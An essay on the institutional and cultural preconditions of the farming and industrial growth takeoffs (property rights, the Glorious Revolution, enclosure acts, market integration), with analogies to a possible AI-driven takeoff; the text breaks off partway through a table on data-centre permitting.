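# Institutional and cultural prerequisites of past growth takeoffs and their counterparts for AI

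## Growth takeoffs, institutions and the question about AI

A growth takeoff is a lasting rise in an economy's growth rate. At least two have happened, one with farming, which began about 10,000 years ago, and one with industry, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Both involved new techniques and changes in how people lived together. Farmers came to treat fields and stored grain as their own. Industrial Britain had a strong parliament, a market in public debt, patent law, many skilled craftsmen and a public interested in useful science. Historians have tied the timing and pace of industrialisation to each of these, though they disagree about which caused growth and which only accompanied it.

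Some economists and AI researchers expect AI to cause another takeoff, faster than the earlier ones. Their arguments usually depend on how well machines can replace human labour. Law, government and habit get less attention, although these tend to change more slowly than software. If industry could not have grown without new institutions and a new culture, growth driven by AI may need comparable changes, and may be delayed until they happen.

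### Foraging, farming and industry

A growth mode is a long period with a roughly steady growth rate. The best-known attempt to measure such modes is the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). Hanson took estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces, from two million BC to the present and looked for a small set of steady growth rates that would reproduce them. He estimated that the world economy doubled about every 230,000 years under foraging (roughly 0.0003% growth a year), about every 900 years under farming (roughly 0.08%) and about every 15 years under industry (almost 5%).

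In Hanson's model, each mode begins as a small sector inside the older economy. It grows at its own steady rate from the start, but total growth speeds up only once the new sector has become large. The simplest version adds the sectors together. Hanson preferred a version that combines an old sector x and a new sector y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which is a plain sum when a = 1. The economy switches from the old growth rate to the new one quickly when a is higher, and slowly when a is near zero. The best fit gave an a of about 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.09 for the arrival of industry. Hanson interprets this to mean that farming competed with foraging for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and farms adopted industrial techniques. In this version, industry's underlying doubling time is about six years,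 and the transition to industry is still under way.

Only the industrial figure rests on good records. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson had only two population estimates, about ten thousand people around two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he called the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". Many of the estimates for the farming era go back to Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which gives totals for many countries at dates centuries before anyone counted their inhabitants.

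It is also unclear whether foraging had a steady growth rate at all. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen, 2020) compares the growth of forager groups in written records with rates that archaeologists infer from radiocarbon dates. The recorded groups mostly grew by 1% to 3% a year, fast enough to turn a hundred people into billions in under 2,000 years. The archaeological rates over long periods are nearer 0.04%, which still means doubling about every 1,700 years, far faster than Hanson's average. Tallavaara and Jørgensen think that populations rose quickly and then collapsed, and that radiocarbon dates are too coarse to show more than the long-run mean. They also argue that foragers could not keep growing unless their environment became more productive. If so, Hanson's doubling time of 230,000 years is an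 average over many booms and crashes and reflects little steady improvement.

Researchers also dispute whether growth moved in steps. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the rival view that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, and judged most of the premodern data "extremely unreliable". One influential series for the years from 10,000 BC to 400 BC came, as far as Garfinkel could tell, from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. A one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well. David Roodman, who built a long-run growth model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay that growth can accelerate without strict proportionality. In Roodman's equation the growth rate equals s·y^B, where y is output and s is a constant, so any B above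 zero makes growth accelerate. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55. Yet when Roodman fitted this smooth curve to data up to 1700, it implied only about a 10% chance of output as high as that of 1820, and Roodman accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes.

In *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, Holden Karnofsky treats it as undisputed that the phase since the Industrial Revolution is much shorter than the earlier ones and has had dramatically faster growth. Hanson's figures for the earlier modes are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

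### Institutions and culture

In *Institutions* (1991), the economic historian Douglass North defined institutions as "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction". North's *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* gives a shorter definition, "the rules of the game in a society". North gives enforcement as much weight as the rules, because an unenforced rule does little to make a bargain safe, so an institution includes both a rule of social life and what enforces it.

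A merchant court is an example. Merchants who send cloth to a distant port have to trust buyers they may never meet again. North points out that cooperation comes easily among a few people who deal with each other repeatedly and know each other's record, but is hard to sustain among many strangers who meet once. A court that will seize the goods of buyers who do not pay gives them a reason to be honest, which makes trade between strangers worthwhile.

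Culture is the beliefs, values and habits that people pass on and that shape what they do without a formal rule. (North also counts customs and codes of conduct as institutions, but separating culture from institutions makes it easier to ask which had to change.) One example is the standing of merchants. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, in *Institutions Matter, But Not as Much as Neo-institutionalists Believe* (2021), notes that Confucian countries ranked merchants below peasants and that none of Shakespeare's plays celebrates a bourgeois. Such contempt can steer ambitious people away from trade without any legal enforcement.

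Useful institutions do not appear just because people would gain from them. North's example is the suq, the bazaar of North Africa and the Middle East, which has lasted for thousands of years without published prices or fully standard weights and measures. Traders make money by knowing more than the people they trade with, so the most successful have little reason to want better public information.

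### Necessary, sufficient and pace-setting conditions

Saying that growth "depended on" courts or banks can mean three things. A condition is necessary if the takeoff would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it would have caused the takeoff by itself. It sets the pace if its own slow change determines how fast the takeoff can go. McCloskey compares good institutions to oxygen, which everyone needs to live but which does not explain anyone's life.

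In an invented example, the people of a poor island start to sell dried fish abroad, and within a generation the island's income is doubling every ten years instead of every two hundred. The island has a court that makes foreign buyers pay. Nobody would ship fish on credit without it, so the court is necessary. It is not sufficient, because it existed for a century before anyone worked out how to dry fish so that it would keep. Once exports begin, they grow only as fast as the islanders can add boats. Learning to build boats takes seven years and each shipwright can teach only one apprentice at a time, so the number of shipwrights can at most double every seven years. The supply of shipwrights therefore limits the speed of growth. Shipwrights are not strictly necessary, since the islanders could have bought boats abroad at a high price and taken off more slowly. The court does not limit growth,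 because it can hear ten times as many cases once the island appoints more judges.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A similar island that took off without any court would refute the claim that the court was necessary. One could test whether the supply of shipwrights limited export growth by checking whether exports grew faster after shipwrights' training was shortened.

Suppose a neighbouring island has no court, but its merchants keep a common list of buyers who have cheated and refuse to deal with anyone on it. If the list works, both islands needed some way to make buyers pay, and a court was only one way to do it. North describes a similar practice among Jewish traders in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, who collectively shut out agents who broke their commercial code.

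Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard, made the same point about whole countries. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) called Marx's claim that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future a half-truth, because latecomers often industrialised at a different speed and in a different way. England could rely largely on free markets. Germany was short of capital for industry, and large banks supplied it. In Russia, which was more backward still, the state took on a larger and more direct role. Albert Fishlow (2003), in a review of the book, explains that the contrast between what other countries had achieved and stagnation at home created a political tension, which pushed people to invent substitutes for what they lacked. Lehmann-Hasemeyer and Wahl (2020), in *The German bank-growth nexus revisited*, describe Gerschenkron's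 view as being that other moderately backward countries could follow the German example, with governments supporting modern financial institutions.

Scholars still disagree about how much the German banks contributed. The historian Carsten Burhop, whose work the University of Toronto's *Summaries of Lectures in ECO 303Y1* discuss, agrees with Gerschenkron about the period up to the mid or late 1880s but partly sides with the critics about the years after that. Fishlow criticizes Gerschenkron for paying too little attention to the interests that competed for control of the state and to the many countries that failed to develop. Gerschenkron's latecomers also had a model to imitate and foreign technology to borrow. An economy on the edge of an AI takeoff would have no forerunner, although it would start with far more developed courts, banks and companies than Britain had in 1750.

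### What an AI takeoff would be

An AI takeoff is a possible sharp acceleration of technical progress and growth, driven by AI systems that do most of the work. The economic argument starts from the scarcity of human labour. A growing economy can turn its output into more machines, but not, in the same way, into more people. In Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson examines many growth models and shows that they typically predict explosive growth if AI lets capital substitute for labour, because more capital then yields more output, which pays for still more capital.

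Hanson gave further reasons to expect machine labour to speed up growth in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Firms could make capable machines in much less time than it takes to raise and educate a human worker, which alone might double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so a workforce made of computers would get cheaper at that speed. Faster growth would also bring computing more money and more users, which would improve it faster. If the next jump were as large as the past ones, which Hanson puts at between 60-fold and 250-fold, the world economy would double in a week to a month. That range extrapolates from two jumps, one of them very poorly measured, so it is a weak forecast, but the argument about machine labour does not depend on it.

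AI systems in late 2026 do a good deal of expert mental work, including programming and research mathematics, though less reliably than their best results suggest. People still do most of the work in the economy, which an AI takeoff would change.

### Three possible answers

AI-driven growth may have to wait for social change on the scale of that in the earlier takeoffs. Its pace would then depend on legislatures, courts and public attitudes. Much of the work would be done by AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through software, payments or people. However fast the software improves, it can take years to settle who is liable for an agent's debts, where new power stations may go and which decisions people will leave to machines. North's bazaar supports this answer, because better rules failed to develop there for a very long time even though the possible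 gains were large.

Another possibility is that AI-driven growth needs social change but brings it about quickly enough that it does not limit the pace of growth. Countries would feel Gerschenkron's tension between promise and stagnation, and feel it strongly if one country began to double its output every year or two while its rivals did not. Hanson expects organisations to put fast machine minds in positions of authority and sideline slow committees and regulators. If a law tried to ban cheap machine workers, he expects the profits to feed a large black market unless enforcement were global and draconian. The weakness of this argument is that people would still have to change most of the rules, and a booming economy does not by itself shorten lawsuits or bring elections forward.

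Alternatively, AI agents may need few new institutions. A company can already own property, sign contracts and borrow money, and an AI agent can work inside one much as an employee does. Hanson's forecast fits this view in one respect, because most of its conclusions about wages and wealth hold whether machine workers are illegal, owned, or free and in debt. If so, existing institutions would matter as much as ever, but they would have to serve a far larger and faster workforce than the human one they developed to serve, and nobody has yet tried that across a whole economy.

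The right answer may differ from one condition to the next. Investors might find the money for a data centre in months while courts take a decade over liability, and a single slow condition could hold back the rest. The main historical conditions and their nearest counterparts for AI are these:

| Condition in past takeoffs | Counterpart for AI-driven growth |
|---|---|
| Farmers' rights to fields and stored crops | Rights over computing power, data and what AI agents produce |
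| Property law, markets and permission to build roads and canals | Permission to build data centres and power lines; markets open to AI agents |
| States able to tax, borrow and enforce law | Governments able to tax, supervise and protect an AI-driven economy |
| Banks, tradable public debt and securities markets | Capital for chips, data centres and power stations |
| Craftsmen with know-how learned by practice | AI workers that firms can copy |
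| A culture of sharing and applying useful knowledge | Open or secret circulation of what AI systems discover |
| People and companies able to own, contract and sue | Legal capacity for AI agents, or companies that act for them |
| Free workers who keep what they earn | Rewards or controls that make AI workers productive |

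## Property rights and the beginning of farming

A farmer clears ground, sows grain that the family could have eaten, and waits months for a crop. The work makes sense only if the farmer can expect to keep much of the harvest. Among foragers, by contrast, a hunter who brings home a large animal is usually expected to share the meat. As *The economics of early inequality* points out, sharing protects people against bad luck and injury, and mobile foragers can store little food anyway.

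A custom of sharing food can keep people from taking up farming. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, retell the story of two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, who came across cultivated rice about half a century ago and planted some in their group's territory. Other Batek harvested it, and because custom obliged them to share any large amount of food, the crop went to the whole group and the two men gave up.

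*The First Economic Revolution* (North and Thomas, 1977) argues that ownership was central to the origin of farming. Where anyone may hunt a herd, a hunter who spares a pregnant animal leaves it for someone else, so nobody gains much by conserving the herd or learning to breed it. A band that can exclude outsiders keeps the benefit of any improvement. North and Thomas thought that people moved into farming as hunting became less productive, farming became more productive or the workforce grew. Exclusive rights then made it worthwhile to invest in farming.

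This account has two problems. A band's right to exclude outsiders does not help a farmer whose own neighbours eat the crop, as happened among the Batek. The account also depends on farming having been a better use of people's time than foraging, or having become so as the population grew, and later evidence casts doubt on both.

### Farming without a higher yield

Samuel Bowles, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, compared the calories produced by an hour of farming and an hour of foraging. The farming figures covered 15 crops similar to the earliest ones, grown without draught animals, and the foraging figures came from five recent hunter-gatherer populations. On average, the crops yielded only 63% as many calories per hour as wild foods. Adjusting for the risk of a failed harvest, or for the long wait before harvest, lowered the figure to just under 60%.

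Five modern populations are weak evidence about people who lived 11,000 years ago. Bowles and Choi argue that the comparison is probably biased against foragers, because farmers had long ago pushed them off the best land, but they accept that they cannot rule out a productivity advantage for early farming. Population pressure does not explain the change well either, because the first farming in the Levant followed almost eight centuries of stationary or falling population.

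Farming produced far more food per hectare than foraging. A hectare of wheat in early Neolithic Europe could supply more than two-thirds of the calories for a family of five, whereas comparable foragers used about 60 square kilometres per family. Land was plentiful, so using less of it was no great benefit in itself. Bowles and Choi base their explanation on the fact that a family can watch over a hectare and a grain store but not 60 square kilometres of moving game.

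### Why neither change could easily spread alone

In their model, members of a group meet in random pairs, each bringing some food, and follow one of two strategies. A Civic shares equally but fights anyone known for refusing to share. A Bourgeois, a name borrowed from the biologist John Maynard Smith's theory of animal contests, defends his own food and usually leaves other people's alone. Because possession is sometimes unclear, a Bourgeois disputes the other person's claim with probability m, which is high for wild game and low for a planted field. Each side wins half of the fights, and the loser suffers harm c, which is greater than v, the value of the food.

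If b is the share of the group that is already Bourgeois, the expected gain from being Bourgeois rather than Civic is

b·c − ½[v(1 − m) + c(1 + m)].

With b near zero this is negative, because a lone Bourgeois has to fight everyone. It becomes positive once b passes [v(1 − m) + c(1 + m)]/2c. If the food is worth 1 (v) and the harm from losing a fight is 2 (c), then at m = 0.8 respecting property is advantageous only when more than 95% of the group already do it. When possession is clearer and m is 0.2, the threshold falls to 80%, which is still high.

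Equal sharing discourages farming in particular, because neighbours take a share of the crop without supplying any of the seed. A forager who gathers three sacks of food and a farmer who sows one sack and reaps four both have a net yield of three. If each gives half to a neighbour, the forager keeps one and a half sacks. The farmer keeps two but has already used one as seed, which leaves a net gain of one. In a group made up entirely of Civics, a farmer therefore does better than a forager only if farming's net yield exceeds foraging's by more than the whole investment, which here means a harvest of over five sacks.

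In a group with many Bourgeois members, by contrast, the farmer normally keeps the harvest, and people quarrel less over crops than over wild food. If farming reduces disputes enough, it can be the better choice even if it yields somewhat less than foraging. More farming also makes property easier to respect, because more of the group's wealth is in fields, pens and stores. The group therefore has two stable arrangements, foraging with sharing and farming with private property, and a few people who switch to the second on their own will usually be worse off.

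To explain how a group adopts property rights, Bowles and Choi assume that people occasionally do something other than what benefits them most. Usually too few do so at once, and the group slips back. Sometimes enough people claim and respect property at the same time to pass the threshold. This is more likely in settled groups, since a family that stays in one place has a house and stores that are clearly its own. The world's climate became warmer and steadier about 11,700 years ago, which let more groups settle and, in this account, helped bring about first property and then farming.

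### The simulation and its re-test

An earlier paper by Bowles and Choi, *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013), used a computer simulation in which farming and private property could develop together. The simulated people live in groups, sometimes move between them, and either farm or forage. They follow one of three rules for dividing food: always share, share and punish those who refuse, or respect possession. The yield from farming varies with the climate, which the simulation takes from ice-core records in 20-year steps. In the simulation, farming and farming-friendly property rights emerged together, around when archaeologists date the first farms. The Santa Fe Institute (2013) summarized the result as two changes that each depended on the other.

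A simulation with so many assumptions can produce the right date even if some of them are wrong. Elizabeth Gallagher, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas therefore rebuilt it and varied 11 of its quantities at once, as they describe in *Why we think the very first farmers were small groups* (The Conversation). They drew 12 million combinations from realistic ranges and scored each by how many people were farming by 9,000 years ago. Property rights still mattered, and farming could still emerge when it yielded less food than foraging. *Analyzing the parameters that made societies likely to adopt agriculture* (Packham 2015) reports that the migration rate and the probability of conflict between groups made little difference.

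The re-test also exposed a weakness. In the simulation, farming did best in groups of around four to six people who only rarely tried a new way of behaving. Some of the first farming villages were much larger. Bowles and Choi concede that in a settlement of perhaps a hundred families, chance deviations might never have changed the rule in the time available. They suggest that villagers there may have discussed and agreed on a new rule, and communal buildings at some early sites offer a little support for this. If so, the simulation explains why the change was difficult, but not how the best-known farming villages made it.

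### Which came first in the archaeological record

By 2019 Bowles and Choi thought that property had usually come before farming, among settled foragers with rich local food supplies. They had earlier believed that the two developed together from the start. At Huaca Prieta, on the coast of Peru, people lived by fishing with nets and floats before they added beans, avocados and other crops. The native peoples of California had well-established property in stores, boats and fishing gear, yet did not farm before Europeans arrived. Farming without suitable property rules seems to have been fragile. At Ohalo II, in the Levant, settled foragers grew wild cereals 23,000 years ago and then stopped, and archaeologists have found nothing comparable in the area from the next eight millennia.

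The rarity of independent farming also fits this explanation. Farming began independently in perhaps a dozen places at most, although nearly all foragers knew how plants grow. Large parts of Australia suit crops that people in nearby New Guinea were growing 7,000 years ago, but Australians remained foragers until the late eighteenth century. Among 870 small-scale societies that ethnographers recorded, mostly in the twentieth century, 46% got at most 15% or at least 85% of their food from farming, while only 21% got between 35% and 65%. If people had simply divided their time according to yields, we would expect more societies to mix farming and foraging, although differences in soil and climate could account for some of the shortfall.

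Ownership left few traces before writing, so it is a reasonable guess, not an observation, that families at Huaca Prieta owned their nets. In *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, Andrea Matranga offers a rival explanation that doesn't start with a change in property. Matranga argues that the seasons became more extreme, so foragers began to store wild food for the lean months and had to settle beside their granaries. Storage and settlement then made cultivation much easier to develop. But even a shared granary needs some rule about who may take from it, so this account mainly changes the order of events rather than removing the need for an institution.

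The evidence suggests that farming could probably last only where those who sowed had some assurance of getting the harvest. This did not require individual ownership in the modern sense. In some early farming communities, families or lineages held garden plots. At Çatalhöyük, in Anatolia, people kept farmed food in what look like private stores but displayed, and presumably shared, what they hunted.

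### Cereals and the first states

No government enforced these early rules. According to Bowles and Choi, people in south-west Asia had domesticated cereals by about 11,500 years ago, and the first state there arose about 5,500 years ago. The gap between domestication and the first state was almost 4,000 years in China and nearly 8,000 in northern Peru. Bowles and Fochesato (2024), in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, place lasting differences in wealth at least four millennia after farming began in western Eurasia.

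In *The Origin of the State* (2022), Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argue that the type of crop helps explain why some farming societies later acquired rulers and others did not. Farmers have to harvest cereals within a short season and store them for the rest of the year, so a robber or tax collector knows when to come and what to take. Many root crops can stay in the ground until needed, and they spoil soon after digging. Grain therefore gave would-be rulers something to seize and farmers a reason to want protection from robbers. On this view, a food surplus is not enough to produce a state, because people who can keep their surplus out of reach need not support an elite.

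A simple comparison of grain-growing and root-growing societies would not prove this, since rulers may also have made their subjects grow grain. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali therefore used the difference between the calories that local soil and climate could yield from cereals and from roots and tubers, which is set by nature but influences what people plant. Their data on the number of levels of authority above the local community came from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, which covers more than a thousand traditional societies. They found that growing cereals led to more levels of authority, but found no similar effect for the general productivity of the land. They also followed countries over time, using the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, which changed the best crop in many places. These results also supported the explanation based on cereals over the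 one based on productivity.

Most societies in the atlas lived thousands of years after the first states, so the test is better evidence about the link between grain and hierarchy than about how the first rulers gained power. It also provides little evidence about property within early farming villages. But it suggests that hierarchy followed from a kind of farming that was already under way, so a state was probably not a precondition for farming.

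In *The Economic Origins of Government*, Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring (2023) found that people in southern Iraq were more likely to form states, dig canals and put up administrative buildings where a river had changed course and left fields dry. Households that had watered their land straight from the river now needed canals, which they could not easily build alone. The dry land also offered less to seize, so if early governments arose mainly to extract food, they should have been less likely to appear there.

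Both findings can be true. Storable grain made a government easier to fund, and a shared need for water gave people in southern Iraq a reason to accept one. However, southern Iraq is a single, unusually dry case, and farmers elsewhere could rely on rain.

### Chips, data centres and model weights

Bowles and Choi thought their approach might also apply to the information economy. In their 2018 lecture slides, *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origin of Private Property*, they asked whether a new software app or a hit song is like a cow, which is easy to own, or like a kudu, a wild antelope that is hard to own. AI involves assets of both kinds. A data centre is expensive, fixed in place and easy to fence, like a field with a granary. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, are a file that a thief can copy without removing the original.

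The early farmers' worst difficulty, persuading most of their neighbours to adopt a new idea of ownership, has no close counterpart for AI, because courts already recognise a company's claim to the chips it buys. Chips and data centres are ordinary property, and developers protect their weights through contracts, secrecy and trade secret law. The owners of AI therefore already meet this first condition (whether AI agents could own anything themselves is a separate matter). Ownership of data is less settled, since many developers can train on the same text at once and its author may object to all of them.

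Legal title does not guarantee that an owner keeps the harvest. If rivals can steal a model's weights and sell the same service, the developer has paid for the training but must share the income, much like the farmer who sowed a sack of grain and kept only half the crop. Such theft would weaken the incentive to train expensive models, but it would do less to discourage investment in data centres, which earn money from whichever models run in them.

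## Property law, markets and permission to build

Rich Londoners in the early seventeenth century had to worry about the king keeping their money, much as early farmers had to worry about neighbours eating their crops. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. At the end of the year he paid the interest but refused to return the principal, and the lenders received nothing for the next several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and repaid the money only in 1628.

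North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the English economy could not keep developing while its rulers could break their promises to respect property. A ruler gains by making such a promise, because people then invest and lend, but once they have, the ruler gains by breaking it. In ordinary times, wanting to borrow again restrains the ruler somewhat. In a war that threatens the throne, however, the ruler needs money immediately far more than future credit. The promise is therefore credible only if somebody else can stop the ruler from breaking it.

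In their account, the Glorious Revolution of 1688 provided that restraint. William of Orange, the Dutch head of state, invaded at the invitation of seven English aristocrats, James II fled, and Parliament gave the throne to William and his wife Mary. After that, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan. Parliament could audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. The arrangement lasted because the threat of removal was believable after two kings had lost their thrones, and because Parliament now voted the Crown enough tax to remove much of its motive for seizing wealth. Parliament could not easily commit the same abuses itself, since granting a private favour at public expense now required the cooperation of the Crown, Parliament and the courts.

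North and Weingast's main evidence is public borrowing. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. They take this as a sign that all property had become more secure. That is a large inference, because a state can become a reliable borrower without farmers' land becoming any more secure. They accept that data on the wider economy are too sparse for a full test, and that the common law might eventually have restrained the Stuart kings without a revolution.

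### Was property unsafe before 1688?

In *Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), the economic historian Gregory Clark used land prices to test the claim that 1688 made property safer. Suppose a field brings in £5 a year in rent. Buyers who accept a 5% return will pay £100 for it. If they fear that the king may confiscate it and want 7% for the risk, they will pay only about £71. If the claim is right, land prices should have risen relative to rents after 1688, lowering the return on land.

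Clark used a large sample of assets belonging to charities between 1540 and 1837, including land, houses, tithes and private bonds. The return on land was stable through the upheavals of the seventeenth century and up to 1749. Clark concluded that "nothing special happened in 1688" for most private investors, and that private property had been secure since at least 1600. In later work, Clark extends the claim to medieval England. The method can detect insecurity, since it shows an effect on prices when Parliament sold the royal estates in 1650, which buyers might have had to give back if the monarchy returned.

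However, charities may have been unusually safe owners. Bottomley (2023), in *Institutional Change and Property Rights before the Industrial Revolution*, points out that robbing a hospital was very damaging politically for a king, and that he had easier victims. Charities also never died, so they escaped the payments the Crown demanded when land passed to an heir. Christopher Clay's earlier study of private land sales from 1650 to 1814 did find that land prices rose relative to income.

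Bottomley's own evidence concerns wardship. If a landowner with land under the old military form of tenure died and left a child as heir, the Crown could take custody of the child and part of the estate until the child came of age. It usually sold these rights to a courtier or other favourite. When the Crown sold its own land, plots liable to wardship fetched 10% less than exempt plots. So some property was less secure than Clark's evidence from charities suggests. But in 1646 Parliament abolished the court that ran wardship, and it confirmed the abolition in 1660, so this improvement came a generation before the Glorious Revolution.

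Interest rates give North and Weingast little more support. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that rates on British government debt stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars. These rates moved with Dutch rates and were no lower than those of European countries that protected property less well. Private borrowers did not benefit quickly either, and Stephen Quinn's study of one prominent London banker's loans found that the Revolution seems to have raised their rates. London rates had already been falling for a long time before the Revolution. Sussman, in *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited*, used the city government's accounts to show a fall of 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century, most of it matching a similar fall in Amsterdam.

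A defender of North and Weingast can reply that heavy wartime borrowing pushed rates up while greater trust pulled them down, and that lenders needed years of good behaviour before they believed in the new system. North and Weingast wrote that expectations changed as people gained experience of it. This is compatible with Sussman and Yafeh's conclusion, which is only that markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. But the benefit took forty years to appear, and it came during a decline in rates that Britain shared with the Dutch, so it is very hard to credit to one event in 1688.

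The new rules also had precedents. According to Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, the Declaration of Rights of 1689 said only that parliaments ought to meet frequently, and a fourteenth-century statute had already called for one every year. Parliament had audited royal spending in the 1620s and abolished the king's special courts in 1641. Murrell (2017), in *Design and evolution in institutional development*, likewise treats the reforms of 1688 to 1701 as one element in a much longer evolution. Pincus and Robinson nevertheless think the Revolution was a turning point, because political practice changed even where the law did not. Parliament now met every year, for an average of 112 days, almost double the earlier figure. Between 1689 and 1714 it passed more than twice as many statutes per session as before.

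### Rights that owners could change

Many of those statutes rearranged property, and some scholars think this mattered more than protecting it. In his chapter *Property Rights* (2016), the political scientist Gary Cox accepts that the courts had protected ordinary English property reasonably well since the thirteenth century. He sees 1688 as a watershed for the narrower right to develop property, for which people had previously applied to either courtiers or members of Parliament. In their Works in Progress essay *The secret cause of the industrial revolution*, Kara Dimitruk and Ben Southwood go further and argue that property rights across early modern Europe held back growth because they were "too strong and too rigid".

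Family estates were a large part of the problem. Under a strict settlement, the person in possession of an estate was in effect a tenant for life and usually could not sell it, mortgage it or grant a long lease. The tenant and the heir could agree to change the terms only when the heir reached 21. *Property Rights and Parliament in Industrializing Britain* (Bogart and Richardson, 2010) cites estimates that such settlements covered between a quarter and three-quarters of the land in England at their peak. Zenobia Hough, who petitioned Parliament in 1697, had a buyer for some houses, fields and a water mill near Manchester but could not sell them because the settlement gave control to her husband, who had been missing for 14 years.

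Shared rights also made it hard to change how land was farmed. On about a quarter of England's arable land at the start of the eighteenth century, each villager farmed strips scattered through large open fields, and everyone's animals grazed there after the harvest. A farmer who wanted to sow turnips or clover in the fallow year had to keep the neighbours' animals off them, which was nearly impossible without general agreement. *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839* (Clark and Clark, 2001) estimates that common land made up only 27% of the total in 1600 and that private property was already the norm. Most owners therefore had rights to their land, but many had no practical way to change those rights.

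Parliament could change property rights through private acts, each of which dealt with a single estate, village or road. In 1695 the Duke of Bedford wanted to build a dock at Rotherhithe, on the Thames near London. His son was dead, so there was no adult heir who could join him in changing the settlement on the property. The duke and his relatives petitioned Parliament, which passed an act placing the property in trust so that the family could raise the money. The dock opened in 1700, and by 1756 Rotherhithe had three docks for building ships.

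An enclosure act, which divided a village's shared land into separate private holdings, took more steps. The residents debated the plan at public meetings and drew up a petition, typically signed by the holders of four-fifths of the rights. Parliament heard any counter-petitions and appointed commissioners to carry out the act. Surveyors mapped every strip, pasture and building, owners submitted claims at further meetings, and the commissioners decided which were valid. They then issued a map of the new fields, roads and owners, which bound everyone, including those who had opposed it.

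Parliament once required unanimous support from local landowners. It accepted 90% by the 1740s, 80% by the 1750s and 75% later in the century, so a single objector could no longer block a scheme. Turnpike acts let a trust charge tolls on a road that had been free to use, and buy land along the route. If an owner would not agree on a price, a commission could set one and force the sale.

According to Works in Progress, Parliament passed 3,233 estate acts between 1689 and 1830, and 3,682 enclosure acts between 1600 and 1815, nearly all after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The number of acts of all kinds rose from about 25 a session before 1689 to between 50 and 75 in the following decades, and eventually to 200. The busiest period for rearranging land came two generations after the Revolution, which is evidence against a sudden effect.

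Parliament could have been a bottleneck if it had passed such acts only when it suited itself. Bogart and Richardson tested this by comparing yearly changes in the number of acts with changes in foreign trade and in the real interest rate, which affected how much people stood to gain from a new road or a rearranged estate. Because the acts might have increased trade, Bogart and Richardson also used the width of tree rings in Britain and its trading partners, which reflects growing weather that Parliament could not influence. They also checked their results against acts that followed the same procedure but did not affect rights to land. They found that Parliament passed more property acts when demand for them rose and fewer when it fell, at a reasonable and stable cost, so Parliament probably did not set the pace of this kind of investment. The test does not measure how much the acts added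 to growth, and Bogart and Richardson say only that the acts may have accelerated it.

The evidence on the effects of enclosure is better. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, by Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer, compares parishes using all the enclosure acts from 1750 to 1830. Because villages with the most to gain may have been the most likely to enclose, the paper uses a feature of the parliamentary process that made some parishes more likely to get an act for reasons unrelated to their farming. Enclosure significantly raised crop yields and made land ownership more unequal. Some villagers also lost ill-defined rights to the commons without adequate compensation. The acts were flexible partly because Parliament represented landowners, and people who owned no land had little say in them.

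### Good markets without industry

Better transport joined local markets. In 1705 the journey from London to Birmingham, about a hundred miles, took 65 hours. Over the eighteenth century, road freight costs in constant prices fell from around 1.2 shillings per ton-mile to 0.7, and canals and improved rivers carried heavy goods for much less. Cheshire could concentrate on cheese and Stoke on pottery, and wheat prices converged across the country.

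If well-functioning markets were enough to start industrialisation, other places with good markets should have industrialised at about the same time. Carol Shiue and Wolfgang Keller examined this in *Markets in China and Europe on the Eve of the Industrial Revolution* (2007) by measuring how closely grain prices in different towns matched and moved together across Chinese and western European markets. Prices in two towns stay close when merchants can easily bring grain from one to the other during a shortage.

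Using grain prices, Shiue and Keller found that markets in China and western Europe as a whole performed about equally well in the late eighteenth century, although China began to industrialise some 150 years later. English markets performed better than those of the Yangzi Delta, one of China's richest regions, and better than those on the European continent. This is strong evidence that good markets were not sufficient for industrialisation, though very good markets may have been necessary. Markets also improved at the same time as growth rather than well before it, so growth may have improved markets as much as markets promoted growth. Grain prices are weaker evidence of how easily people could borrow or reorganise land, where England may have differed more.

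### Permission to build for AI

A company that wants to build a data centre in the United States or Britain has little reason to fear that the government will seize it. Its difficulty is closer to that of the Duke of Bedford, who owned the land but could not use it as he wished. In the United States, the power to refuse or delay a project is spread among several bodies:

| Who decides | What they can refuse or delay |
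|---|---|
| City councils and county boards | Zoning changes and building permits; some have paused all new data centres |
| State legislatures | Any new construction in the state, by passing a moratorium |
| Utilities and grid operators | A connection to the grid, until they have studied and built the necessary upgrades |
| State utility commissions | Routes for new power lines |
| Federal land agencies | Lines and buildings on federal land |
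| Courts | Approvals that broke the required procedure |

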